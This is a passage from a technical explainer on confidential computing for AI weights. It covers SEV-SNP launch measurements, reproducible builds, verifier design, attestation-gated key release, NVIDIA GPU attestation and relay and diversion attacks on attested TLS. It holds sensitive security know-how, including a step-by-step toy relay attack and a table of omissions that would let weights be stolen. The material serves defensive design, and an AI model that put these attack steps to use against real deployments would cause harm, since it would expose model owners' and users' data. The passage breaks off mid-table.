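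The tool also needs the number and type of virtual processors, because the digest covers their initial register values. The same software therefore has different digests on a machine with four virtual processors and one with eight. The hosting company Onidel tells its customers to specify AMD's Milan processor for one of its products and Turin for another.

Onidel's *AMD SEV-SNP Expected Launch Measurement Verification* also tells customers to run the tool in a trusted environment, not on the machine being measured. The cloud provider Verda publishes a script that instead runs inside the virtual machine being measured and, by default, computes the expected digest from files in that machine's own boot directory. This can catch an honest mistake, but an attacker who has replaced the image can also replace the script with one that prints "match".

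#### Why builds have to match byte for byte

Compiling the same source code twice often produces two different files. The compiler may insert the date or the name of the directory it ran in, or the second build may pick up a newer version of a library. The programs may behave identically, but their measurements differ unless the build is reproducible.

A tenant that compiles an image once, computes the expected digest from those files and uploads the same files to the cloud doesn't need a reproducible build, because it has no second build to match. Asad and colleagues are therefore too strict, for this kind of tenant, in presenting reproducibility as a condition for computing the digest at all. Reproducibility becomes necessary when the provider compiles one of the components, or when the tenant wants to be sure nobody has tampered with its build machine. It is also necessary when an outsider,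 such as a hospital that runs the company's model on its own servers, wants to connect the measurement to source code it can read.

A tenant that did not develop the software can seldom check a report against its own reference values. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 TEE projects from the Azure and Google Cloud marketplaces and a public list of software for Intel's SGX. For 88 of them, the source code, the reference value or both were missing. The researchers tried to rebuild the other 27 and obtained a measurement that matched the reference value for ten, in three cases only after the developers supplied unpublished details.

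The obstacles to reproducing builds were mostly mundane. One build of CCF, a Microsoft framework, matched only after its developers disclosed the directory they had compiled it in. SGX versions of the MongoDB database and the Nginx web server generate a new certificate during each build and include it in the measured files, so no two builds can match. Ten of the 12 SGX developers the researchers interviewed said they neither prioritised nor considered reproducibility.

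These results may be too pessimistic for a tenant starting today on AMD. SGX accounts for 95 of the 115 projects, and nearly a third of those are academic prototypes. All four SEV-SNP projects with both source and a reference value were reproducible from public instructions, though four is a small sample. The choice of build tools seems to matter more. Among the non-academic projects, three of the seven that used tools such as Nix or Bazel, which fix the version of every dependency, were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 with no identifiable build system. Teams that choose such tools probably care about reproducibility already, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

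### Using values that somebody else supplies

A tenant often has to get some reference values from a vendor or provider, most commonly for the virtual firmware. If the supplier publishes only a hash, the tenant has to trust the supplier to have built harmless firmware and to have protected the page or account where it published the hash. The hosting company VPSBG publishes the firmware file for its measured-boot service, information about the build and a script for rebuilding the file. A tenant that rebuilds the file and gets the same bytes no longer has to trust VPSBG's build machines, but it still has to read the source code or trust it.

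Suppliers also need a common format for these values. *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report* (Glaze, 2024), a draft standard from an engineer at Google, proposes one that could let verifiers load the values automatically. A common format saves work but doesn't make the values more trustworthy.

A supplier could also publish an honest value for most customers but give one customer the value for an image with a back door. Public logs defend against this. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes a design for protecting the proxies that forward requests to language models, in which the operator enters every release in a public log. The client reads the source, rebuilds it and stores the measurement only if it matches the operator's published manifest and the manifest's log entry is valid. The client rejects a log that has been forked to show different people different histories,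 or rolled back to an earlier state. WhatsApp uses a related check, in which the user's device compares the machine's measurements with a third-party ledger before it connects, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025).

A tenant who relies on a log trusts that everyone sees the same entries and that somebody competent examines them. A back door can go unnoticed in a public log for months if nobody reads the code. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* acknowledges that its audit relies on review rather than proof, and keeps the trusted code small enough for one user, or that user's coding agent, to check.

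#### Attesting the build

If a build can't be made reproducible, an attestation report can be used instead to show which source a program was built from. *Kettle* (2026) describes a system that compiles software inside a fresh confidential virtual machine. It records the hashes of the source, the dependencies, the compiler and the finished program in one document, then requests an attestation report with the hash of that document in the report data. A tenant who checks this report knows which source produced the program, without compiling anything. The tenant has to recognise Kettle's own measurement, so Kettle's image has to be reproducible. Making that one image reproducible is easier than doing so for every program, but the tenant now depends on the chip maker for the build as well as for the running machine.

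The same technique can work with secret source code. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), a builder inside a TEE certifies that source code with a particular hash produced a program with a particular measurement. The program goes only to the machines that will run it, not to the verifier. This could suit a model owner who wants to run proprietary serving software on a hospital's servers. The hospital can't learn what the software does from a hash of source code it hasn't seen, so the design combines the certified build with an audit.

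### Approving a signer instead of a measurement

An identity block makes the secure processor refuse an image that doesn't match the signed digest and policy, but only if the hypervisor submits the block. According to AMD's specification, if the hypervisor leaves it out, the launch goes ahead and the report contains zeros where the hash of the signer's key would be. A tenant that relies on the block therefore has to reject reports where that field contains zeros or the hash of an unfamiliar key.

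For the company in the example, the refusal adds only a little security. A wrong image that starts without the block still can't get the key to the weights, because its report fails the check. The refusal is more useful against mistakes, since a machine with the wrong image stops before it can take on any work.

The larger benefit is that the verifier can approve a signer instead of a list of digests. AMD also allows a second key, the author key, to sign the first. A company could keep the author key offline, give each team its own signing key, and have the verifier check only the hash of the author key.

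The drawback is that anyone who steals an approved signing key can approve their own image. Old images are also a problem. If release 8 has a serious flaw, the provider may still have its image and signed block, and the signature is still valid. The block therefore has a field for the image's own security version number. The company can raise this number with each important fix and have its verifier reject any image with a lower one.

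Contrast uses the block without giving anyone this power. In ECDSA, the signature scheme AMD uses, anyone can calculate a public key from a message and a signature. Edgeless Systems fixes the signature at a constant value and calculates the public key that makes it valid for a given block. Nobody has ever held the matching private key, so nobody, including Edgeless Systems, can sign a different block with it. Each combination of digest and policy then has its own public key, so the tenant gets the check at launch but has to approve every new image separately.

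### Updating the list

A list of approved measurements can grow quickly. If the company keeps two releases in service, on three sizes of machine and with two builds of the provider's firmware, it needs 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 measurements. *Kettle* recommends recording the software version, the platform and the required firmware level beside each measurement, so that a policy can accept everything from a certain version onward. It also recommends rebuilding each release before adding it to the list. Tenants who don't want to follow every release can import a signed list from a third party, but they then have to trust that party.

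The company has to add the new measurement before it starts any machine with the new release, or its own verifier will reject those machines. It can delete the old measurement once the last old machine has stopped. For an urgent security fix, it may have to delete the old measurement sooner and accept an interruption.

Deleting a measurement affects only later checks. A machine that already has the key keeps it, so the company must also shut that machine down. Raising the minimum firmware version also affects only later checks. If the company raises it before the provider has updated its servers, new machines fail the check, but if the company never raises it, the provider can keep using any old version its servers still permit.

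Alibaba Cloud's *Use Inclavare Containers to implement remote attestation* (2024) gives an example of reference values for Intel SGX. The tenant runs the verifier on its own premises and gives it a short file with approved measurements, approved signers, and minimum values for the product number and the security version. A separate command tests the file against sample evidence before the tenant uses it. The sample file sets the minimum security version to zero, which every version meets, so a tenant that keeps this value can't use the version number to keep out old software.

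### Running a verifier or hiring one

A tenant that runs its own verifier doesn't have to trust another company's decisions, but it must maintain the software. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) explains that this work grows because each kind of TEE has its own report format and clouds wrap the same report in different ways. Trustee, a widely available open-source verifier, has 11 separate modules and treats AMD and Intel chips on Azure as different platforms from the same chips elsewhere.

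These modules are also a security risk. They parse data from machines that may belong to an attacker, and some depend on large libraries written in C, a language in which parsing errors can let an attacker take over the program. Trustee runs the modules inside the verifier, so a flaw in the module for an unused platform could corrupt the results for the platform the tenant uses.

A hired service takes over this work, usually for a fixed set of platforms, but the tenant then has to trust the results that the service signs. The tenant can rely on the service a little less by having it return the measurement and doing its own comparison with the list, though a dishonest service can still return a false measurement.

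A company that rents one kind of machine from one cloud is probably better off running its own verifier, because it needs only one module. Hiring an outside verifier makes more sense for a company with many kinds of hardware and few people to maintain the code.

#### Evidence that brings its own checking code

TrustMee is a proposal to reduce the maintenance burden. The rented machine sends its evidence with either a small program that checks that kind of evidence or a reference to the program. The program is in WebAssembly, a portable format designed for running untrusted code in a sandbox, where it can't reach the rest of the computer. The verifier runs the program, which parses the report, checks the signature and certificates, and returns the contents in a common form. The verifier then applies the tenant's policy.

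An attacker could send a checking program that approves everything, so the verifier hashes the program and identifies its signer before running it. The tenant's policy has to list that hash or signer, for example AMD's signing key, as a reference value. The verifier must also choose the policy without relying on the program's output. Otherwise a malicious program could label its evidence as Intel's, and the verifier would apply the rules for Intel.

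The sandbox protects the verifier, even from an approved program with a bug. It limits how much computing a program can do and blocks network access for programs from unknown signers. TrustMee can also check evidence about software above the hardware. Contrast puts a hash of its container rules in the report, and Trustee can show a tenant only the hash of such rules. A TrustMee program reads the same kind of rules and lists the container images and commands they permit. The tenant can then approve "these images, with debugging off" without approving a new hash for every deployment.

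Sadri Sinaki and colleagues compared how quickly their prototype and Trustee checked reports, averaging 50 runs for each setting, with the checking program already loaded. The prototype took 3.67 times as long as Trustee to check AMD reports. When the verifier did the cryptography outside the sandbox, this fell to 1.47 times, a difference of less than 3 milliseconds. The prototype checked Intel TDX and SGX evidence in 3.3% and 6.7% less time than Trustee because it used a faster library. It took about three times as long as a conventional verifier with the same library. An AMD checking program also takes about half a second to compile the first time it is used. None of these delays matters much to a company that checks a report once, when a machine starts.

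The tenant still has to decide whose programs to approve, and TrustMee can't detect an approved program that checks evidence incorrectly. TrustMee also relies on its sandbox to contain these programs, and the sandbox's compiler has had two known bugs on ordinary server processors that could have let a program escape.

### What a pass proves

Provided that the chip maker's hardware and keys are sound and the verifier has made every check, a pass proves that:

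- a genuine AMD processor running SEV-SNP produced the report;
- the firmware was at least as new as the tenant's minimum;
- the virtual machine started with exactly the measured contents that the tenant approved, under an acceptable policy;
- software inside the virtual machine supplied the report data after the verifier had chosen its nonce;
- the holder of an approved key authorised the image, if the tenant uses identity blocks and checks the signer.

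A matching digest shows only that the software's bytes are the approved ones, not that the software is safe. If the company's serving software has a bug that lets a user download the weights, the digest will still match and the key server will release the key.

A pass also does not rule out leaks through side channels, or show that the provider's hypervisor is behaving well outside the protected region. The launch digest covers only the state at launch, so an attacker may have broken in since. Asad and colleagues point out that this can happen even before the report is produced. The attacker can then make the compromised software request a report with the attacker's own key in the report data. That report passes because it has the right measurement and a fresh nonce.

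## How does a model owner tie the release of weights to a report?

A passing report shows that approved software started on a genuine processor. The key server must then send that software the key to the weights, and it can only do so over the provider's network. If it sent the key unencrypted, the provider could copy it. The report therefore has to authenticate a public key whose matching private key exists only inside the rented machine, and the key server encrypts its reply with that public key.

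Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a reference design for this exchange. On an AMD processor, it could run as follows:

1. The model owner encrypts the weights with a data key before uploading them. It encrypts the data key with a second key, which stays in its key server. The provider's storage holds the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key.
2. The confidential virtual machine starts and copies both from storage. A program inside it, the loader, generates a new key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
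3. The key server sends a nonce. The loader hashes the nonce together with its public key, puts the hash in the report data and requests a report.
4. The loader sends the key server the report, the public key and the encrypted data key.
5. The key server checks the report against its reference values and recomputes the hash. If everything matches, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again to the loader's public key and sends it back.
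6. The loader recovers the data key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

Each step blocks a particular theft, so leaving one out can undo the rest.

| Omission | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The owner uploads unencrypted weights | The provider can copy them from storage, whatever the report says |
| The key server doesn't compare the measurement | An attacker's own program, running on a genuine processor, gets the data key |
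| The key server ignores the debug bit | The approved loader gets the data key, and the hypervisor reads it from the loader's memory |
| The key server doesn't check the nonce | An attacker who has extracted the private key from an old machine can reuse that machine's report |
| The key server doesn't compare the public key with the report data | An attacker forwards a genuine report with a different public key, and the server encrypts the data key for the attacker |
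| Nobody reviews the loader | An approved loader may write the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk |

Encrypted weights are still worth guarding, because a thief can store them and wait for the key to leak or the cipher to weaken. A cipher can also safely encrypt only a limited amount of data under one key, and a large model, or several models sharing a key, may exceed that limit.

The loader can't contain secrets, since its image isn't encrypted and anyone can inspect its contents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that works with many models. The owner then has one small program to review and doesn't need a new measurement for every new model.

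The measurement also has to cover the program that receives the key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes why the launch digest doesn't do this with Kubernetes, a system that starts and schedules containers across many machines. Containers start after the virtual machine has launched, so two containers on the same virtual machine have the same launch digest. A key server that checked only the digest would give either container the other's keys. Confidential AI's system therefore releases a key only to a container with a particular image and particular start-up arguments. Other containers can fetch the encrypted weights but not the key.

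### Where to keep the key server

The most convenient key server is the one the cloud provider already offers, which may support attestation rules without extra work. But anyone who can edit those rules can also remove them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account on AWS, finds the encrypted weights and grants that account permission to decrypt them. The provider could also bypass the rules, so this arrangement doesn't suit an owner who wants protection from the provider.

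The owner can instead run a key server on its own machine. The provider then has no access to the keys, but the owner has to protect them and write or maintain the code that checks reports, and it is easy to make mistakes in that code.

The model owner can also run the key server inside a TEE, so that the key is generated there and never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this, because it prevents even the model owner's staff from taking the key. This option is the hardest to operate. Some TEEs have no lasting private storage, so the key is lost if the machine stops, and the owner has to keep the machine running permanently or preserve the key some other way.

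A key server on their own premises seems the sensible choice for most owners who mainly worry about the provider. Owners can reduce the remaining risk by logging every decryption and, for especially dangerous models, keeping the server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

### Why a processor report doesn't cover the GPU

A large model runs mostly on GPUs, which the hypervisor attaches to the virtual machine. The hypervisor could attach a GPU with its protection switched off, or a device that only imitates a GPU, without changing the launch digest. The loader would then decrypt the weights and send them to a device whose memory the provider can read.

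NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have a confidential mode for this purpose. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU agree on a secret key when the machine starts. The driver and firmware use this key to encrypt everything that crosses PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver puts encrypted data in a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU copies and decrypts it. Both ends count the messages, so a recorded message fails if someone resends it. Newer hardware can encrypt the connection directly and skip the bounce buffer.

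In this mode, the GPU also closes its hardware debugging port, stops the server's management controller from reaching tenant data, and turns off performance counters, which could reveal what the GPU is computing. A developer mode keeps the encryption but leaves the counters on, so a model owner has reason to refuse a GPU in that mode.

The GPU has to produce its own report because encrypting the connection doesn't identify the device at the other end from the driver. An impostor can agree on a key as easily as a real GPU can.

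### What a GPU report contains

NVIDIA's GPU attestation resembles AMD's design. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the system, each GPU has a device identity key fused into the chip. The GPU derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and a chain of certificates links that key to NVIDIA. The report contains the verifier's nonce, a set of measurements, and a block of data that identifies the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU.

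The verifier uses those identifiers to download two reference integrity manifests, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. These are signed files of reference values, which NVIDIA often calls golden measurements. The verifier then compares each measurement in the report with the allowed values in the manifests.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the facts that the check establishes. The main ones are:

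- The GPU's certificates are valid and NVIDIA hasn't revoked them.
- The signature and nonce are correct.
- NVIDIA signed both manifests, and their versions match the driver and VBIOS on the GPU.
- The measurements match.
- Secure boot is on, meaning that the GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA.
- Debugging is off.

In a sample result published by Intel (2026), the GPU's certificate expires in the year 9999, so in practice NVIDIA can withdraw trust from such a GPU only by revoking its certificate.

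These checks don't cover the model or the tenant's own software, so the processor's report has to. The tenant also can't calculate the reference values. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its manifest service explains that NVIDIA generates the manifests when it builds each driver and VBIOS. Anyone can download them from a public address, and an IETF page shows entries for network cards and switches as well as GPUs. But a tenant who downloads a manifest still has to trust NVIDIA that the firmware it describes is sound.

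#### Local and remote verification

NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes two ways to make the comparison. A tenant can send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which returns a signed result, or run NVIDIA's verifier locally. NVIDIA calls the remote service "most secure" in the title of *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*.

That label is hard to justify for a model owner who can maintain a verifier. Local verification uses the same manifests and revocation data as the remote service, and the owner can see how the software produced its result. The remote service does save work and, like Intel's service for Intel processors, adds no new party to trust.

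The tenant still depends on NVIDIA with either option. Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, can run a local GPU verifier, but it still fetches manifests and revocation status from NVIDIA. If it uses the remote service and that service is down, Intel returns no result at all. The nonce can also expire during a long delay, and the machine then has to start again. NVIDIA's set-up instructions for Trustee, the open-source verifier, also use NVIDIA's remote service by default. An owner who installs Trustee to make its own decisions has to change that setting.

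A "local" GPU check can also run inside the rented machine. The owner then relies on a program it can't see, so the processor's report has to cover that program. The owner can avoid relying on it by having the machine forward the GPU's evidence to the key server, which checks it instead.

### Binding the GPU to the processor

Valid reports from a processor and a GPU don't prove to a model owner that the two chips are in the same machine. An attacker could pair the processor with an unprotected GPU and get the GPU report from a genuine GPU in another machine. Researchers have demonstrated that a GPU report can be borrowed this way. Putting the same nonce in both reports shows that both are recent, but it doesn't prove that the chips are in the same machine, because the attacker can forward the nonce to the genuine GPU.

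In Intel's method, called composite attestation, software collects evidence from the processor and the GPU separately. Intel Trust Authority checks the processor's quote, sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, and returns both results in one signed document. Intel prefers this to checking the GPU alone because a GPU needs a TEE on the processor to manage its data and set up the encrypted connection. But Intel's signature on the combined document doesn't by itself show that both sets of evidence came from the same machine.

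*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) goes further by putting the GPU's evidence inside the processor's. Software in the virtual machine first obtains the GPU report, then includes it in the user data that the TDX quote covers. An AMD report has only 64 bytes for this, which is enough for a hash. One possible formula is:

report data = SHA-512(nonce ‖ loader's public key ‖ GPU report)

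A SHA-512 hash is 64 bytes long. This formula lets the key server detect whether anyone between it and the machine has replaced the GPU report or the public key.

But the processor signs whatever hash the software supplies, including the hash of a report from a GPU in another building. The binding therefore depends on the measured software. The driver has to confirm that the report it passes on comes from the GPU at the other end of its encrypted connection. *C8s* (2026), a paper on a confidential version of Kubernetes, accordingly calls the processor the "attestation trust anchor" of a machine with GPUs. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), a draft standard for Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, covers cases where the relying party must verify that all the components are cryptographically bound before it releases a key.

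At start-up, NVIDIA's software lets programs run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. The driver records this in a setting called the ready state. Software inside the virtual machine controls that setting, so this safeguard too is only as reliable as the image that the processor measured.

### Several GPUs and the links between them

Large models are usually split across several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results through switches over fast links called NVLink. Anyone who could read this traffic would see data derived from the users' prompts and the weights, even if every GPU passed its own check.

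To encrypt traffic on the links between GPUs, a Hopper GPU would have to pass it all through its copy engine, which slows it down, according to PyPI's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)*, the notes to an NVIDIA tool. NVIDIA therefore offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which leaves the links unencrypted. In this mode, one virtual machine gets all eight GPUs and all four switches in the server, and the switches must also produce reports. Blackwell GPUs encrypt the links in hardware, for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine.

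NVIDIA's *Architecture* gives the order of the checks for Hopper. The tool first counts the GPUs and switches and confirms that each is in the right mode. It verifies the reports from the GPUs, then those from the switches. It then checks the topology (which devices are connected to which) and finally sets the GPUs' ready state. Without the topology check, eight genuine GPUs and four genuine switches would pass even if one link led to something else. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a server passing every stage, with one nonce for the GPUs and another for the switches. Tenants can't change the policy files that the tool applies, so an owner with stricter requirements needs its own additional check.

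These checks can't detect a probe on an unencrypted Hopper link. NVIDIA aims to stop simple physical attacks, such as attaching a device that reads the PCIe connection, but not sophisticated ones. A model owner who worries about the people in the data centre has good reason to insist on Blackwell.

### Accelerators that can't produce a report

Some AI chips have no confidential mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that an owner can still attach such a chip to a TEE on the processor, with hardware or the hypervisor blocking everyone else's access to the chip. They add that this approach isn't fully secure, because the data travels to the chip unencrypted.

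Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes the company's research into a design in which only a small loader, running in a separate virtual machine, would handle decrypted weights. A key server releases the decryption keys once a TPM, a security chip that records each stage of start-up, shows that the loader is the approved one. The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which signs code after several engineers have reviewed it. Most of the serving software would run outside the trusted part, where engineers can change it often, and would use the loader like an accelerator that accepts encrypted data and returns encrypted results. The loader also decrypts prompts, as does the API server, which processes each request and encrypts it again before passing it on.

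This design protects the weights from a break-in elsewhere in Anthropic's software, but not from the provider. Anthropic writes that there is no well-established way to share encrypted memory with an accelerator, and that for now it will rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre. It describes the work as early and does not commit to a product. It also urges chip designers to add confidential computing to their accelerators, which would reduce the amount of hardware and software that has to be trusted.

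### The Weight Custody Manifest

A key server needs written rules, and when a model runs on a customer's machines, both the model owner and the customer want to know the rules. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for writing such rules. It is still a preview. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes the format in an article for the Agentic AI Foundation.

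The manifest identifies a set of weights. It also lists the measurements of the approved serving software and the kinds of evidence the machine must supply, including GPU evidence where the policy requires it. The builder, which owns the model, and the custodian, which runs the key server, both sign the manifest. The key server stores the identity of the manifest it accepts. Otherwise, an attacker could write a manifest that approves the attacker's own software, sign it with valid keys and send it with the request.

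The release then follows the steps described above, with a single-use nonce and a public key tied to the report. Siddique demonstrates the decision with two requests. The first contains the approved measurement, and the key server releases the key. The second differs only in its measurement, as it would if someone had modified the serving software. The key server refuses this request because the new measurement isn't on the list. To approve the modified software, the parties would have to issue a new manifest.

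The permission also expires. A machine that holds the key must renew its permission at set intervals, and if it misses a renewal, it must stop serving the model and erase the key. This lets the owner withdraw a model from a customer's building without sending anyone there. The owner still depends on the serving software to erase the key, and on a clock that the customer can't set back. Siddique acknowledges that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the key has gone from memory.

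Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration runs the key server and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests that accompany the format show that the decision rules work as written, but they use invented certificate roots and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. OPAQUE says that it has run the full exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud, but users can't confirm this by running the public tests.

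### Cohere's Model Vault

Cohere began selling a confidential version of its Model Vault hosting service on September 16, 2026. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the service combines a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Each customer gets a dedicated deployment. Because Cohere owns the model, the customer's main concern is the privacy of its prompts, which Cohere says neither it nor the cloud provider can read.

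According to Cohere, every response comes with an attestation report that customers can check with open-source tools. Cohere has registered the reference values with Intel Trust Authority, so a customer can confirm that the machine has genuine hardware and is running the software that Cohere registered.

The customer can't yet find out what that software does with a prompt. At launch, Cohere planned to publish the source code of the whole serving system so that auditors could confirm that it doesn't log or export data. Outsiders will also need a reproducible build to connect that code to the registered measurement.

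Kerner adds that it isn't clear whether the check runs on every request or only when the machine starts. A report attached to each response could still contain the result of one check at start-up. Customers who care about this can ask Cohere whether they can supply their own nonce.

### When both sides demand evidence

When a developer's model runs on a hospital's records, the developer wants to keep the weights private and the hospital wants to keep the records private. An ordinary confidential virtual machine keeps the host out, but any software inside it may be able to read everything there. Both sides can therefore check the same report and still worry that the other's code will read their data.

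In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) add a second barrier inside the virtual machine by running each party's code in its own WebAssembly sandbox. The sandboxes can exchange data only through agreed channels. The parties write these channels into a Commitment Manifest, which lists the participants, their code and data, which code may read which data, and who receives each output.

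The exchange begins when one party sends the manifest to an agent, a small trusted program inside the virtual machine. The agent locks the manifest and refuses any replacement. Each party then sends its own nonce. The agent generates a signing key pair and requests an AMD report with this report data:

SHA-256(nonce) ‖ SHA-256(public signing key)

Each hash is 32 bytes long, so together they fill the field. The agent signs the manifest with its private key and sends it to the party along with the report. The party checks that the report is genuine, that the measurement belongs to the approved agent, and that the signed manifest is the one it agreed to. It uploads nothing until these checks pass. When code arrives, the agent compares the system functions the code requests with the manifest and rejects the code if it requests more. The developer and the hospital therefore approve the same rules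 before either uploads anything.

#### What the second barrier costs

The slowdown depends heavily on the task. Multiplying a matrix by a vector took 6.18% longer with both barriers than with neither. Inserting and looking up records in a database took about twice as long, almost entirely because the sandbox is slow at scattered memory access. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, was about 100,000 times slower than 2cVM on a small matrix.

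Thijsman and colleagues also ran a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The table gives the time for 5,000 classifications.

| Program | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Standard native build | 2.404 s | 2.894 s |
| Native build with looser arithmetic rules | 1.281 s | 1.492 s |
| WebAssembly build | 2.696 s | 2.750 s |

With both barriers, the network took 14% longer than the standard build with neither, and was slightly faster than the standard build in a confidential virtual machine. But many developers would use a build with looser arithmetic rules, which WebAssembly doesn't allow. The sandboxed version took 84% longer than that build in a confidential virtual machine. The test also ran on one processor core without a GPU, so it provides little evidence of how much the barriers would slow a large language model.

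#### What can still leak

The manifest controls who may send data to whom, but not what the data contains. If it allows the developer's code to send a diagnosis to the hospital and a usage log to the developer, the code could hide patient records in the log. Thijsman and colleagues propose that the party whose data is at risk supply filters to inspect outputs before they leave. The code could also leak secrets through the timing of its work, which the filters wouldn't catch.

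The prototype isn't ready for real weights or records. It doesn't encrypt its connections or verify who submits code. It also uses only the processor's own report, which wouldn't cover the agent on operating systems that record later software in a vTPM. The guarantees to both sides depend on the agent.

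## Does the report prove who is at the other end of the connection?

The company in the example receives a report over a network connection and can't see which machine is at the other end. Any computer can send a report that another machine produced. An attacker could use their own computer to answer the connection, get a genuine report from the company's real machine and forward it to the company to try to get the key to the weights.

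There are three versions of the problem:

- In a replay, the attacker sends a report recorded earlier.
- In a diversion, the attacker steers the connection to a machine other than the one the tenant meant to reach. That machine can have a genuine processor and run the approved software, and so produce a passing report of its own, but it may be in a building where the attacker can tamper with it.
- In a relay, the attacker's computer answers the connection and fetches a live report from the genuine machine while the tenant waits.

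The key release described earlier puts a nonce and the hash of a public key in the report data. The nonce stops a replay, but an attacker can still carry out a relay by forwarding the nonce to the genuine machine. The hash helps against a relay unless the attacker has the matching private key. Neither measure stops a diversion, because the machine that receives the diverted connection puts its own key in its own report. According to an IETF draft on use cases, stopping a diversion requires tying the evidence to an identifier that the infrastructure provider gave the machine. Proofs of who owns a machine are a partial remedy of the same kind.

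### Attestation before, during and after the handshake

Most of these connections use TLS, which also encrypts ordinary web traffic. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. Attested TLS ties that handshake, or the connection it sets up, to an attestation report. In the systems discussed here, the tenant usually opens the connection and the rented machine accepts it.

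In TLS 1.3, each side picks a secret number and sends the other a public number calculated from it, called a key share. In a toy version, the key share is 5 raised to the secret number, mod 23. If the company picks 6, it sends 8. If the machine picks 9, it sends 11. The company then calculates 11⁶ mod 23 and the machine calculates 8⁹ mod 23, and both get 9. Someone who saw only the 8 and the 11 could find this shared result by trying every possible secret number, but real key shares are far too large for that.

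So far, the company doesn't know who sent the 11. The machine therefore also sends a certificate with a public key, and signs all the messages up to that point with the matching private key, called the signing key below. The machine can use the same signing key for many connections, but the secret number behind a key share should be new each time. Each side then sends a Finished message, which confirms that both saw the same handshake, and application data can follow.

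Attestation can happen before, during or after the handshake. In Intel's RA-TLS, for example, it happens before: the machine generates its signing key inside the TEE, gets a report on that key and puts the report in its certificate. The report already exists when the company connects, so it can't contain the company's nonce. When attestation happens during the handshake, the company sends a nonce in its opening message and the machine returns a report along with its certificate. When it happens after the handshake, the report can include a value derived from the connection's secrets.

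Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, give the following summary of the attacks they and their co-authors have found.

| Time of attestation | Attacks found |
|---|---|
| Before the handshake | Replay and diversion |
| During the handshake | Diversion and relay |
| After the handshake | None listed; formal analysis under way |

### A relay, message by message

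Suppose that, as is common, the machine's report data contains the hash of the company's nonce and the machine's public key. Suppose also that an attacker controls the network and has copied the machine's signing key.

1. The company sends its opening message, with a nonce and the key share 8. The message reaches the attacker's computer.
2. The attacker's computer connects to the genuine machine and passes on the nonce. It uses a key share of its own, 21, which comes from the secret number 13.
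3. The machine has no reason to refuse. It returns its key share, 11, its certificate, and a fresh report covering the nonce and its public key.
4. The attacker's computer sends the company the certificate and the report, but replaces the 11 with its own key share, 21. It signs the messages with the copied signing key.
5. The company finds nothing wrong. The processor's signature is valid, the measurement is on the list, the nonce is the one it sent, and the public key in the report matches the certificate.
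6. The company calculates 21⁶ mod 23, which is 18. The attacker's computer calculates 8¹³ mod 23, which is also 18, and can therefore decrypt whatever the company sends.

The attacker can then pass the company's message to the genuine machine over the other connection, whose shared number is 17. The machine loads the weights and serves the model as usual, so nothing looks wrong afterwards.

The relay works because the report authenticates the signing key, but the key share determines who can read the traffic. Without the copied signing key, the relay fails at step 4. If the report data contains only a nonce, the attacker doesn't need that key and only has to pass whatever ordinary certificate check the tenant makes.

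### What the formal analyses found

Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, and several co-authors looked for such attacks with ProVerif, a tool that analyses a mathematical model of a protocol. In the model, an attacker can read, block and alter every message, and ProVerif searches for a sequence of steps that breaks a stated security goal.

Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* reports diversion attacks on two protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF draft for attestation during the handshake. Sardar (2025) gives the results for each security goal. Both protocols protected the integrity of the evidence and the secrecy of the keys, but only the IETF draft guaranteed that the evidence was fresh. Neither authenticated the server in the sense the researchers required, and neither tied the evidence to the particular TLS connection.

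The later work, on relays, started from a model in which the researchers had already fixed the diversion attacks. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists seven values that a machine could put in its report data during the handshake.

| Contents of the report data | Where used |
|---|---|
| Random number from the client's TLS opening message | Meta's original design for WhatsApp |
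| Separate attestation nonce from the client | None listed |
| Early exporter, a value calculated from the opening message | None listed |
| Server's public key | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
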